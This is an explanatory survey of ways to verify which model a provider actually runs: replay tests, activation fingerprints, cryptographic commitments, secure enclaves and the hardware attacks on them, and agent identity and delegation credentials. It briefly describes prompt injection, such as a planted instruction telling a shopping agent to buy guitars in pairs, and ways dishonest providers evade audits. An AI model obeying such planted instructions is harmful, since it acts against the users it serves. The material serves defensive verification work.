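Re-running a model can give a different answer because of rounding in floating-point arithmetic. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the batch size affects which GPU program (kernel) runs and therefore how the sums round. In a mixture-of-experts model, other people's requests can also affect which parts of the network a token passes through. These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

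He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that kernels whose results don't depend on the batch remove much of the variation between runs on fixed hardware. An auditor with the same setup could then require identical results. But Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical tests to remain necessary, because providers use several kinds of GPU and their own serving software.

### Replaying with the same random numbers

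Token-DiFR, the first of two tests that Karvonen and colleagues propose, removes the deliberate randomness in token selection and measures the remaining variation. A model gives each candidate token a score, called a logit. A common sampling method adds random noise, scaled by a setting called the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce it exactly.

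For example, the candidates for the next word in the bearing report might be suppliers A, B and C, with logits 5.0, 4.6 and 2.0. At temperature 1, the seed might give noise of 0.2, 0.9 and −0.3. The totals are 5.2, 5.5 and 1.7, so the reply should say B. If it says A, the auditor records the gap, 5.5 − 5.2 = 0.3. In general, when the auditor's choice is $\hat{t}$ and the provider's is $t^*$, the score for that position is

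$$\delta = (\ell[\hat{t}] + T g[\hat{t}]) - (\ell[t^*] + T g[t^*]),$$

where $\ell$ is the logit, $g$ the noise and $T$ the temperature. The score is zero if the two choices agree. The auditor caps very large gaps, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold taken from honest runs.

Honest providers' tokens matched the auditor's over 98% of the time. But a slightly altered model's tokens often matched more than 95% of the time, so the test needs a lot of text to tell an altered model from an honest one. The table shows how well the test's scores separate altered from honest runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested, when at most 1% of honest batches are falsely flagged. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

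| Tokens checked | Weights rounded to 4 bits | Attention cache rounded to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A three-page bearing report has perhaps 2,000 tokens. That is enough to detect 4-bit weights but not to reliably detect the 8-bit cache, which would save a cheating provider less. The temperature change went undetected because the honest runs came from different GPUs and varied by about as much. When the auditor used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even that change.

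The seed also makes the test harder to fool. A simpler test ignores the seed and measures how likely the reply's tokens are under the promised model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by lowering the temperature of a 4-bit model until the average likelihood matched the expected value, after which the test did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model. Rinberg and colleagues use the same kind of replay against a hacked server that smuggles out the model's weights hidden in ordinary replies. They estimate that replay would slow the theft by a factor of more than 200.

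To use Token-DiFR on everyday traffic, the provider has to accept a seed from the customer and disclose how its software turns the seed into noise. At temperature zero there is no noise, so anyone with the weights can run the test without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B this way, using 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per service. Groq's scores were consistent with the nearly full precision it advertises, and Silicon Flow's with its advertised 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation template, which probably explains much of their distance. A high score therefore shows that a service runs something other than the reference, but it takes further investigation to find out whether the cause is fraud, a bug or a harmless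 choice of settings.

A dishonest provider could also serve the promised model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures. The experiments don't cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model checks them.

### Fingerprints of internal activations

When the auditor's token matches the provider's, Token-DiFR learns nothing about the computation behind it. A model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, carry far more information. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues published in 2025, has the provider save a fingerprint of them while it writes:

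1. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the final layer's activations and notes the positions and sizes of the 128 largest.
2. It packs these into 258 bytes, about 8 bytes per token, and sends them along with the reply.
3. The auditor passes the prompt and reply through its own copy of the model, computes the same activations, and checks that they agree to within a tolerance.

Zhou and colleagues say TOPLOC can detect changes to the model, prompt or precision. Karvonen and colleagues, who propose a rival method, report that TOPLOC misses small changes, such as rounding the weights, because it uses the same tolerance for all models.

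In an alternative method, Activation-DiFR, the provider and auditor use a shared seed to generate the same random projection, which reduces several thousand activations to a handful of numbers. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so the auditor can compare these numbers instead of the full activations. The method detected 4-bit weights perfectly with 4 tokens, at a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. For the 8-bit cache it scored 0.998 with 16 tokens, while Token-DiFR needed thousands. When the provider and auditor used different GPUs, the hardest case, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to match the accuracy TOPLOC reached with 32.

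But a provider can compute these fingerprints after the text is written. Suppose a bearing supplier bribes the provider to put the supplier first in the report. The provider writes the report by hand or with a cheap model, runs the promised model over the finished text once, and sends the resulting fingerprints. The audit passes because the fingerprints are genuine, even though the promised model did not generate any of the report. Rinberg and colleagues therefore call such fingerprints proofs of "reconstructability".

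Karvonen and colleagues reply that a cheat gains nothing this way because it still has to run the promised model. This is only partly convincing. By Rinberg's figures, one pass over finished text takes a third to a tenth of the work of writing it, so a cheat that writes the text with a cheap enough model would still save money. The bribed provider isn't trying to save money. Adding Token-DiFR closes most of this gap, because each token must then also be the one the seed picks.

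### Committing to the whole computation

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, propose a check for which the auditor doesn't need the weights, only a commitment to them. The provider runs the model, stores all the activations in a Merkle tree, and sends the root with its answer. Only then does the auditor send a random number, which picks a path back through the network: one value in the output, one of the values that fed into it, and so on to the input. For each value on the path, the provider reveals all the values that fed into it and the weights on those connections. The auditor checks these against the two commitments and recomputes

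$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big),$$

where $a_i$ are the incoming values, $w_{ij}$ their weights and $\phi$ a simple non-linear function. If the incoming values are 2 and 3, the weights are 0.5 and 1, and $\phi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the provider must have committed to 4. Since it committed before it knew the path, it can't go back and correct only the values that the auditor will look at.

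Early layers of different models compute almost the same things, so a check of one random value would often land there and find nothing wrong. A path always passes through the later layers, where models differ more, and ends at the customer's actual prompt.

On Llama-2-7B, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same machine. The auditor's check took about 12 milliseconds. But each check used about 3.4 MB of data, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and each check reveals some of the weights.

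The evidence that this check catches cheating is suggestive but limited. Anchuri and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat-tuned version on 25 texts and found differences in every block of layers, from about 0.013 in the first to 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge activations that would pass, and across some 3.5 million paths the forgeries never came closer than 0.373 to the true values. These distances between models don't show how often an honest provider with a different GPU would fail the check, which an auditor also needs to know.

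A provider that knows the method could make its cheating harder to detect by changing as little as possible. If it alters one value in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting that value, so the auditor would need about 12,000 paths to catch the change 95% of the time. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against such tailored attacks on language models as an open problem. They argue that the check still works against a provider that routinely substitutes another model, because the substitution changes the computation in many places and gives the auditor many chances to notice.

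### Paying auditors and settling disputes

Auditors may cheat as well. If almost all providers are honest, an auditor who does no work and always reports "correct" will almost always be right. VeriLLM tries to prevent this by making auditors commit first too. Each auditor commits to its verdict and the activations it computed, and a program on a blockchain then picks random positions at which the auditor must reveal its activations. An auditor whose revealed values contradict its verdict loses part of its deposit. Every computer in the network both serves and audits, and the system tries to make the two jobs indistinguishable so that no computer can put effort into only one.

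Wang and colleagues argue that one honest auditor is enough, because it can challenge a false result, and if the dispute continues, the parties fall back on a zero-knowledge proof. They also prove that honesty is each participant's best strategy if the others are honest. This proof assumes that participants want to earn money, so it may not apply to one willing to lose a deposit to promote a particular supplier.

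Refereed delegation settles disputes without a full proof. Two providers run the same job, and a referee steps in only if their answers differ. Both providers commit to their intermediate results, and the referee asks for the result halfway through. If the two agree there, their first disagreement must be in the second half. Otherwise it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed stretch until one step remains, such as a single matrix multiplication, which it recomputes itself. For a job of about a million steps, this takes 20 rounds. Anchuri and colleagues give a protocol of this kind for neural networks. In Verde, the referee recomputes only the operation where the two runs first differ.

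The method is exact as long as at least one of the two providers is honest. If both give the same false answer, there is no dispute, so nobody checks it. The method needs arithmetic that gives identical results on both machines. Otherwise, two honest providers will disagree over a rounding error and the referee will trace the dispute to a harmless step. The customer also has to wait until the challenge period ends before relying on the answer, which a workshop that has run out of bearings may not want to do.

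### Tests that a customer can run alone

All these methods except Token-DiFR at temperature zero need the provider's help. Model equality testing, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, needs only replies. The customer collects replies from the service and from its own copy of the model, and measures how similar they are. With $k$ as a measure of the similarity of two texts, $x$ and $x'$ as replies from the service, and $y$ and $y'$ as replies from the reference, the test estimates

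$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

The measure is zero if both sets come from the same distribution, and positive if replies resemble their own set more than the other. Zhou and colleagues report that, with about ten samples per prompt, the test detected a range of alterations with a median power of 77.4%, so it typically missed an alteration almost a quarter of the time. In mid-2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 Llama services run by nine companies and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

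The method in Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) needs even less text. He gave 165 models simple prompts in four languages, such as to name a random number between 1 and 100. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time in English, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47. A customer can check a service by sending it the same prompts many times and measuring how far the distribution of answers is from that of a trusted copy of the model.

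With all 40 combinations of question and language, Bruckner could set the threshold so that the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors. With eight combinations, about 120 one-word queries, both error rates were 10.6%. The test costs at most a few cents, but it is too inaccurate to justify taking anyone's deposit. If 5% of services were cheating, an error rate of 7.3% would mean that about 60% of the services it flagged were honest. The test is also less accurate when the trusted copy runs at a different company from the one under test. A flag is therefore a reason to check more closely, for instance with Token-DiFR.

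In Bruckner's survey, the answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were as close to those of an open Qwen model as two samples from one model usually are. In 10 of 34 comparisons, answers from two companies serving the same model differed more than answers from some pairs of unrelated models. Bruckner points out that updated weights or openly permitted rounding could also cause such differences.

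### When the provider recognises the test

A provider might learn to recognise test prompts and send only those to the promised model. Bruckner argues that there are endless ways to ask for a random colour or city, and that imitating the promised model on all of them would take nearly as much work as running it. This is plausible, but he hasn't yet tested whether the fingerprint still works when the prompts are reworded. Auditing real requests, chosen after the provider has replied, is a stronger defence because there is no special prompt to recognise.

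*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* hides the test inside the request instead. It assumes the customer already uses encryption that lets the provider run the model without seeing the text. The customer adds three tokens at random places and arranges the request so that they don't affect the real answer. The customer then compares the logits at those places with values that a trusted party computed earlier. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9 on the paper's scale. A model rounded to 8 bits differed by at least 3,499, and a model trained for one more step differed by at least 471.

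A provider that processed only a random half of the tokens would cover all three test tokens, and so go unnoticed, about one time in eight. Leaving out a single token of a 100-token prompt would go unnoticed 97% of the time but save almost no computation. The encryption adds most of the overhead. The fastest version in the paper was about 15 times as fast as a zero-knowledge proof from 2024, but still far slower than ordinary inference.

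Outsiders cannot re-run a closed model because they do not have its weights. A customer who buys the model through a reseller can use the vendor's own service as the reference, as Bruckner does, to find out whether the reseller passes on the same model. To check the vendor, Zhou and colleagues note, a customer can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones. This may reveal a change, but not whether the first version was the promised one. None of the statistical tests on replies can check whether the vendor charged for the right number of tokens.

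The vendor can replay its own traffic to find faults in how it runs the model. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had kept its servers from choosing the most likely tokens, so that some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters, and that the company had taken weeks to notice. Token-DiFR can find faults of this kind. But customers would have to trust the vendor's report of the result unless it gave an independent auditor access to the weights.

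## Relying on secure hardware

Outsiders can't re-run a closed model, but the processor that runs it can sign a statement about the program it has loaded. Intel and AMD make server processors that can set up a secure enclave, a region isolated from the rest of the machine and from its owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys the owner never holds. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as separating three parties: the company that runs the chip, such as Microsoft; the company that secures it, such as Intel; and the customer whose data it processes.

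Enclaves have large practical advantages over proofs and replays. They run ordinary floating-point models at close to ordinary speed, so a provider doesn't have to switch to integer arithmetic. They can keep the prompt private from the machine's owner, whereas a provider that writes a proof normally sees the prompt, as does an auditor who replays the computation. A proof of inference covers only the model, while an enclave can hold the agent's whole program, including its standing instructions and the code that reads a supplier's price list.

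### How a customer checks an enclave

Suppose the research agent runs in an enclave on a rented server, and the workshop wants to send it unpublished drawings of a new axle. Before sending anything, the workshop's agent goes through a procedure called remote attestation:

1. The operator publishes the research agent's program and the hash it should have, known as its measurement.
2. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the code that it loads.
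3. The program inside the enclave generates a fresh key pair and keeps the private key there.
4. The workshop's agent sends a random number.
5. The processor puts the measurement, the random number and a hash of the public key into a report, and signs it with a key that its maker has certified.
6. The workshop's agent traces the signature back to the maker through a certificate chain. It compares the measurement with the published one, and looks for its own random number, which shows that the report is new.
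7. It encrypts the drawings so that only the enclave's private key can open them.

The report has to include the public key. Otherwise the server's owner could get a genuine report from an enclave elsewhere, pass it on with a key of its own, and read the drawings.

Early enclaves held a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP now protect a confidential virtual machine, which has its own operating system and enough memory for a language model. Its software loads in stages, and each stage can update a running value $r$:

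$$r_{\text{new}} = H(r_{\text{old}} ‖ H(\text{component}))$$

Changing, removing or reordering any component changes the final value.

Large models need GPUs, so the protection has to cover GPUs too. ACM Queue describes how this works on NVIDIA's H100. The GPU checks and measures its own firmware as it boots, opens an encrypted session with the driver inside the processor's enclave, and signs a report of its measurements. The customer then has two reports to check, one from the processor and one from the GPU. An Intel service checks the processor's report, forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, and returns both results.

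### What the measurement leaves out

A measurement identifies the code the processor loaded at the start. Model weights are usually too large to include in that first image, so the measured program has to load them later, hash them and add the hash to a report. Web pages, prompts and instructions also arrive later, so the measurement does not change if the research agent follows a hidden instruction on a supplier's page. The program could record a hash of each page it reads, which would help the workshop reconstruct what happened, but the page's content could still be deceptive.

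The measurement covers all of a program's code, including its bugs, so a program that accidentally writes customers' drawings to an unencrypted disk still has a valid measurement. Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it compiles to the published hash. If the operator keeps the source secret, the customer learns only that the program hasn't changed since last time.

The customer also has to trust the chip maker. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the design doesn't prevent a maker and a spy agency from colluding to issue valid attestations for a fake enclave. They couldn't necessarily read an enclave that was already running, but they could add the fake one to a network, perhaps without detection. Outsiders also have trouble inspecting the hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's GPU protection, describes the system as proprietary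 and highly complex.

### What enclaves cost

Measurements of the slowdown from confidential mode vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports that it reduced throughput on the H100 by 4–8%, and by less with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput losses on a Google cloud server with one H100 of about 15% for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 17.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The average wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%, respectively. The larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 in normal mode.

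*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) attributes such differences to the encryption of commands and data passing between chips. Computation inside the GPU is hardly any slower, but each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. One common serving program sends about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Another program lost time because, in confidential mode, the GPU had to wait while the processor read back each token.

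| Setup on NVIDIA B200 GPUs | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | usually about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | about 3% |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% |

Training loses more speed because the GPUs exchange far more data, all of it encrypted. Short replies lose more for a similar reason, and on eight GPUs the loss rose to about 14% for replies of 256 tokens. Even the 39% loss means only about 1.6 times the GPU time, compared with 72 to 94 times for FlashProve. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, assumed that the hardware was secure.

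### A safety test that keeps both sides' secrets

An auditor who tests a model for dangerous behaviour wants to keep the questions secret, so that the developer can't train on them. The developer wants to keep the weights secret. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, let both sides upload their secrets to an enclave:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
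2. An enclave starts from a public software image, generates a key pair, and attests to the image and the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor check the attestation, then upload the weights and the test in encrypted form.
4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the test's code nor the model can tamper with the rest of the enclave.
5. The enclave releases a single overall result. An attestation binds this result to the hashes of the weights, code and questions, and goes into a transparency log, a public append-only list in which anyone can detect later changes to old entries.

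Customers then use the model in another enclave, which compares the weights with the logged hash and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, prompt, answer and test result. So a customer can tell, without seeing the weights or the questions, that a closed model is the one that passed the test. Anyone can rebuild and inspect the software environment, an openness that Schnabl and colleagues compare to that of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for running AI requests on its servers.

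Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow because it ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, without a GPU. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for a GPU without an enclave, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. They expected GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, and the later benchmarks suggest it could be much smaller.

Memory limits also forced the researchers to round the test model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 4 bits. They suggest that a developer could have the rounded model audited and serve the full one, with an attestation that the rounded model derives from the full one. Such an audit seems weak evidence about the full model. The rounded model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test MMLU, while the full-precision version scored 58.9%, although a difference in context size also contributed to the gap.

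### Several agents in one enclave

The bearing report depends on the research agent's code, tools and instructions as well as its model, and perhaps on other agents it consults. Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be slow and wasteful. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports that each machine takes about 18 seconds to start and that a server can run at most about 500 of them. The paper's system, Omega, runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine, with the model on a protected GPU.

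Omega's design uses three privilege levels. A small monitor at the top measures the other software as it loads. Below it, an orchestrator starts the agents and passes on their messages. The agents run in sandboxes at the bottom, where they can't read each other's memory or use the network directly. Every call to a tool or another agent goes through the orchestrator, which checks it against a policy the agent can't change. In one example, a shopping agent reads a planted instruction to always buy guitars in pairs, and a limit of one purchase blocks the second order. The planted text may still fool the model, but the policy limits what the agent can do. However, a purchase limit wouldn't stop the research agent from ranking the wrong supplier first.

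Omega combines the measurements into one identity. It hashes the agent's code, model, fine-tuning and policies, adds hashes of the request and the result, and puts them in a signed report. To save time, it reuses measurements that haven't changed. Attesting to the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, but each new input and output adds only about 0.2 seconds. According to the survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), agents can include this identity in their messages so that others can check it before working with them. An operator could also include such a measurement in the agent's identity certificate.

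Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols, to show that a valid report implies that a genuine Omega system computed the result, provided the hardware's own attestation works. On Omega, each turn of an agent's work took 5–20% less time than with separate confidential machines, but 36% more than with ordinary containers and an unprotected GPU. The prototype doesn't yet separate the privilege levels, so the isolation between agents is still mostly a design. The team estimates that adding the separation would slow the agents by at most 0.03%. They ran the benchmarks without the measured boot. They also assume that nobody attacks the hardware physically.

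### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that let someone with physical access to a server extract secrets from its enclaves. All three use an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail record the encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM interferes with it by making several addresses point to the same memory location. WireTap and Battering RAM appeared first and worked on servers with older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail later worked on current servers with DDR5.

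*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the deterministic memory encryption in server processors, which always gives the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. An observer can't decrypt a value directly but can recognise it when it reappears, and may be able to work it out if the program handles only a few possible values. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers varied the encryption with every write but could protect at most 512 MB of memory. The change for servers raised this limit to 1 TB.

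In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their attack equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted a key on which Intel's attestations depend from a server that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign reports for programs that ran without any enclave. They also presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, which let an unprotected front end for a language model pass NVIDIA's attestation. On AMD's Zen 5 server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

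One compromised server can therefore harm customers who never use it. Whoever holds the stolen key can sign a report with any measurement, including the one the research agent's operator published. The same key works for every later order until someone notices and Intel revokes it, which could justify spending $1,000 and a day's work on the attack, even though nobody would do so to cheat on one €1,800 order of bearings.

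Some attacks don't need physical access. Fabricked, described in a 2026 USENIX Security paper, lets a malicious cloud host read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. It worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from Milan, one generation of AMD's server processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret and the firmware version, so an attacker who has the secret can sign reports as if the chip had the latest updates.

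### What the chip makers answered

Intel and AMD don't plan to fix the memory attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD rules out mitigations for the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD has occasionally gone beyond its stated scope, as in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, where it announced a "defense-in-depth" patch for a different attack that also requires physical access.

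The makers' position is consistent, since they designed server enclaves for data centres that guard their own machines. But Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use enclaves so that customers don't have to trust the operator. Some networks accept any machine with a valid attestation, regardless of its location. Chuang and colleagues also report that Intel ruled out using a microcode update to change the memory encryption of existing processors. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for robust hardware fixes as unrealistic as of 2026, partly because Intel dropped the more resistant design for performance reasons.

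### When the machine's owner is the suspect

Enclaves are still useful if the suspect has no physical access to the hardware. If the research agent's operator rents a server from a large cloud company, the operator can't easily attach a device to the memory, so the workshop relies on the cloud company's physical security. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says this is reasonable for most purposes, but estimates that an attack takes 15 minutes and warns that an insider could carry it out.

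The workshop would also need evidence that the server is in that data centre, because an ordinary attestation doesn't show the server's location. Chuang and colleagues say several blockchain projects are adding location checks, and some plan to accept only listed processors in secure places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes this kind of assurance for confidential virtual machines. The customer then has to trust whoever confirms the location or keeps the list.

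An attestation is little better than the operator's word if the operator keeps the server in its own building and is willing to open the machine. This matters for safety audits because a developer might want to run the test on its own servers. Schnabl and colleagues argued in June 2025 that isolation and memory encryption keep physical attackers out, but this is no longer true of the Intel and AMD processors to which they hoped to extend their method. The auditor could insist on a third party's data centre, but then the developer would have to trust that third party with its weights.

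Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. If an auditor requires all the results to agree, a cheater has to break every type of enclave. But using several types makes the secrets less safe, because breaking any one type can leak the weights or the questions.

Secrecy is also harder to restore than correctness. If a provider forges an attestation for an open model, an auditor can catch it later by replaying a few answers. But once the server's owner has read the workshop's axle drawings, they can't be made secret again.

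## Identity and delegated permission for agents

An attestation identifies a program, but not who is responsible for it. If the bearing report is wrong, the workshop wants to know which company owes it a refund. The supplier wants to know that the workshop's owner allowed the agent to order 400 bearings. Businesses already trade with strangers this way. A supplier ships goods to a company without knowing how its purchasing clerk makes decisions, because it can invoice the company.

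The internet has working tools for both identity and delegated permission. Browsers check a website's certificate on every visit. The OAuth protocol gives software limited permission, for example by letting an app read someone's calendar without learning their password. Checking such credentials takes well under a millisecond, works with closed models and needs no help from the model's provider.

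Many companies don't yet use these tools for their agents. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% use shared API keys for them. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with each request. If three agents share one, the logs don't show which of them placed an order, and the company can't cut off one agent without cutting off all three.

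### Certificates tied to a domain name

The Agent Name Service (ANS) builds on the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, describe how an operator would register version 1.0.0 of a research agent at research.example:

1. The operator proves to a registration authority that it controls the domain, for example by adding a value that the authority chose to the domain's DNS records.
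2. A public certificate authority issues an ordinary web certificate for research.example. A private one issues a second certificate for the name ans://v1.0.0.research.example, which includes the version.
3. The registration authority records the registration in a transparency log.
4. The operator adds DNS records that point to the log entry.

The customer chooses how much to check. At the "bronze" level, it checks only the web certificate. At "silver", it also compares the certificate's hash with one in the domain's signed DNS records. At "gold", it also verifies a Merkle proof that the log contains the registration. If the log is unreachable, the draft lets the customer fall back to silver and record the downgrade. An attacker who can block the connection to the log can therefore weaken the check, unless the agent supplies a receipt from the log that the customer can verify offline.

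To revoke an agent, the authority has the agent's certificates cancelled and adds a revocation entry to the log. It must also revoke a registration if it finds that control of the domain has changed. The draft sets a target of five minutes for a cancelled identity certificate to show up in status checks. An upgrade doesn't cancel the old version automatically, and the draft sets no deadline for retiring it. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* describes a stricter practice of revoking the old version after 24 to 72 hours. Without such a deadline, customers could keep dealing with a version that has a known bug and a valid certificate.

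ANS offers limited protection against impostors. Courtney and colleagues open with a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier, while an attacker has set up a similar-looking domain with a valid web certificate. The attacker could register that domain with ANS too, because registration requires proof of control over the domain but no information about the company behind it. Adding a Legal Entity Identifier, a code for registered companies, is optional. The payment agent still needs the supplier's correct domain or company code from another source.

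The ANS draft records which version of an agent its operator declared and when, and lists proofs and secure hardware for checking the running code as future work. The project's site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, leaves permissions to the applications that use ANS. The Linux Foundation (2026) went further when it announced its intent to launch ANS as a project, saying that users would be able to verify an agent's permissions and whether its code remains unchanged.

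### Identifiers that need no issuer

A decentralised identifier is an identifier its owner creates without asking an authority. KYA-OS, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, uses these identifiers for agents. The identity company Vouched donated it to an industry group, the Decentralized Identity Foundation, in March 2026 (*DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*, 2026).

The agent generates a key pair and keeps the private key. Vouched's *Identity, Delegation & Proofs* describes two ways to turn the public key into an identifier. With did:key, the public key is the identifier, so replacing a lost or stolen key means creating a new identity. With did:web, the identifier points to a file on the operator's domain that contains the current key. The operator can replace the key without changing the identifier, but anyone who takes over the domain can also replace it.

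Anyone can create thousands of such identifiers in seconds, so KYA-OS attaches no permission to them. Permission comes from a verifiable credential, a signed claim that a third party can check without asking the issuer. The workshop's owner might sign a credential that lets the purchasing agent's identifier use the scope "payment:create" until Friday. Scopes must match exactly, so this one wouldn't let the agent issue refunds. For every request, the agent signs a fresh proof with a one-time number, which typically expires after five minutes. The supplier checks the owner's signature, the scope, the dates and the proof. Someone who copies the credential can't use it without the agent's private key.

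The owner can withdraw permission early. KYA-OS publishes revocations as a status list, in effect a signed string of bits with one position for each credential. The supplier downloads the list and looks up the credential's bit. A supplier that refreshes its copy once an hour could accept a cancelled credential for up to an hour. The specification has three levels, and the lowest accepts existing login tokens without requiring support for revocation, so a supplier has to know which level the other side supports.

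Vouched's own product doesn't yet fully follow the specification. Under the specification, cancelling one credential also cancels every permission that derives from it (cascading revocation), but Vouched checks only the last credential in a chain. Vouched also creates and stores the private keys of the agents it hosts, which the specification forbids. An intruder in its systems might therefore be able to sign as any of those agents. Vouched discloses both gaps and warns customers not to rely on cascading revocation until it supports chains.

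### Short-lived credentials and access tokens

Large companies already give identities to their running programs. In SPIFFE, a widely used system for this, an identity server checks properties of a running process before issuing it a credential. Other services check the credential against the company's root key. These credentials expire quickly, so a company usually revokes one by not renewing it. A compromised agent then loses access by the time its current credential expires.

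WIMSE, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), is standardising such credentials for programs that work across several companies' systems. Its drafts include a token that a program uses to sign each request, so a thief would need both the credential and the program's key. Neither SPIFFE nor WIMSE specifies what a program may do, and Otsuka and colleagues rate them as mature for authentication only.

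OAuth gives an agent permission through an access token, which an authorisation server issues with a list of scopes after the user consents. The service that the agent calls checks the token's signature, scopes and expiry. The authorisation server can refuse to issue more tokens, but a service that checks only the token itself will accept the old one until it expires. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one hand-over of permission well, but has no general method for a chain of them and doesn't connect scopes with an agent's abilities.

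Several extensions fill parts of this gap. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) lists token exchange, proof that the sender holds a key, and structured permissions. It argues that no current specification combines them and proposes a way to do so.

### Handing permission on

In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues extend OAuth so that a person can give an agent limited authority and others can trace that authority back to the person. One token identifies the person and another identifies the agent. The person then signs a delegation token that links the two and sets what the agent may do and when its permission expires.

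An agent that hires another agent has to pass on part of its permission. Suppose the workshop's owner allows the purchasing agent to spend $5,000 on parts and freight until Friday. The purchasing agent then allows a freight agent to spend $300 on freight until Thursday. The carrier receives both tokens. It checks that the owner signed the first, and that the second carries a signature from the key named in the first. It then checks that every limit stayed the same or became narrower:

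$$\text{scope}_2 \subseteq \text{scope}_1, \qquad \text{limit}_2 \le \text{limit}_1, \qquad \text{expiry}_2 \le \text{expiry}_1.$$

If the purchasing agent had written "until Monday" in the second token, the carrier would reject it, even though the signature is genuine. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) adds a counter that must fall with each delegation. With a counter of 1, the purchasing agent can delegate to the freight agent, but the freight agent can't delegate any further.

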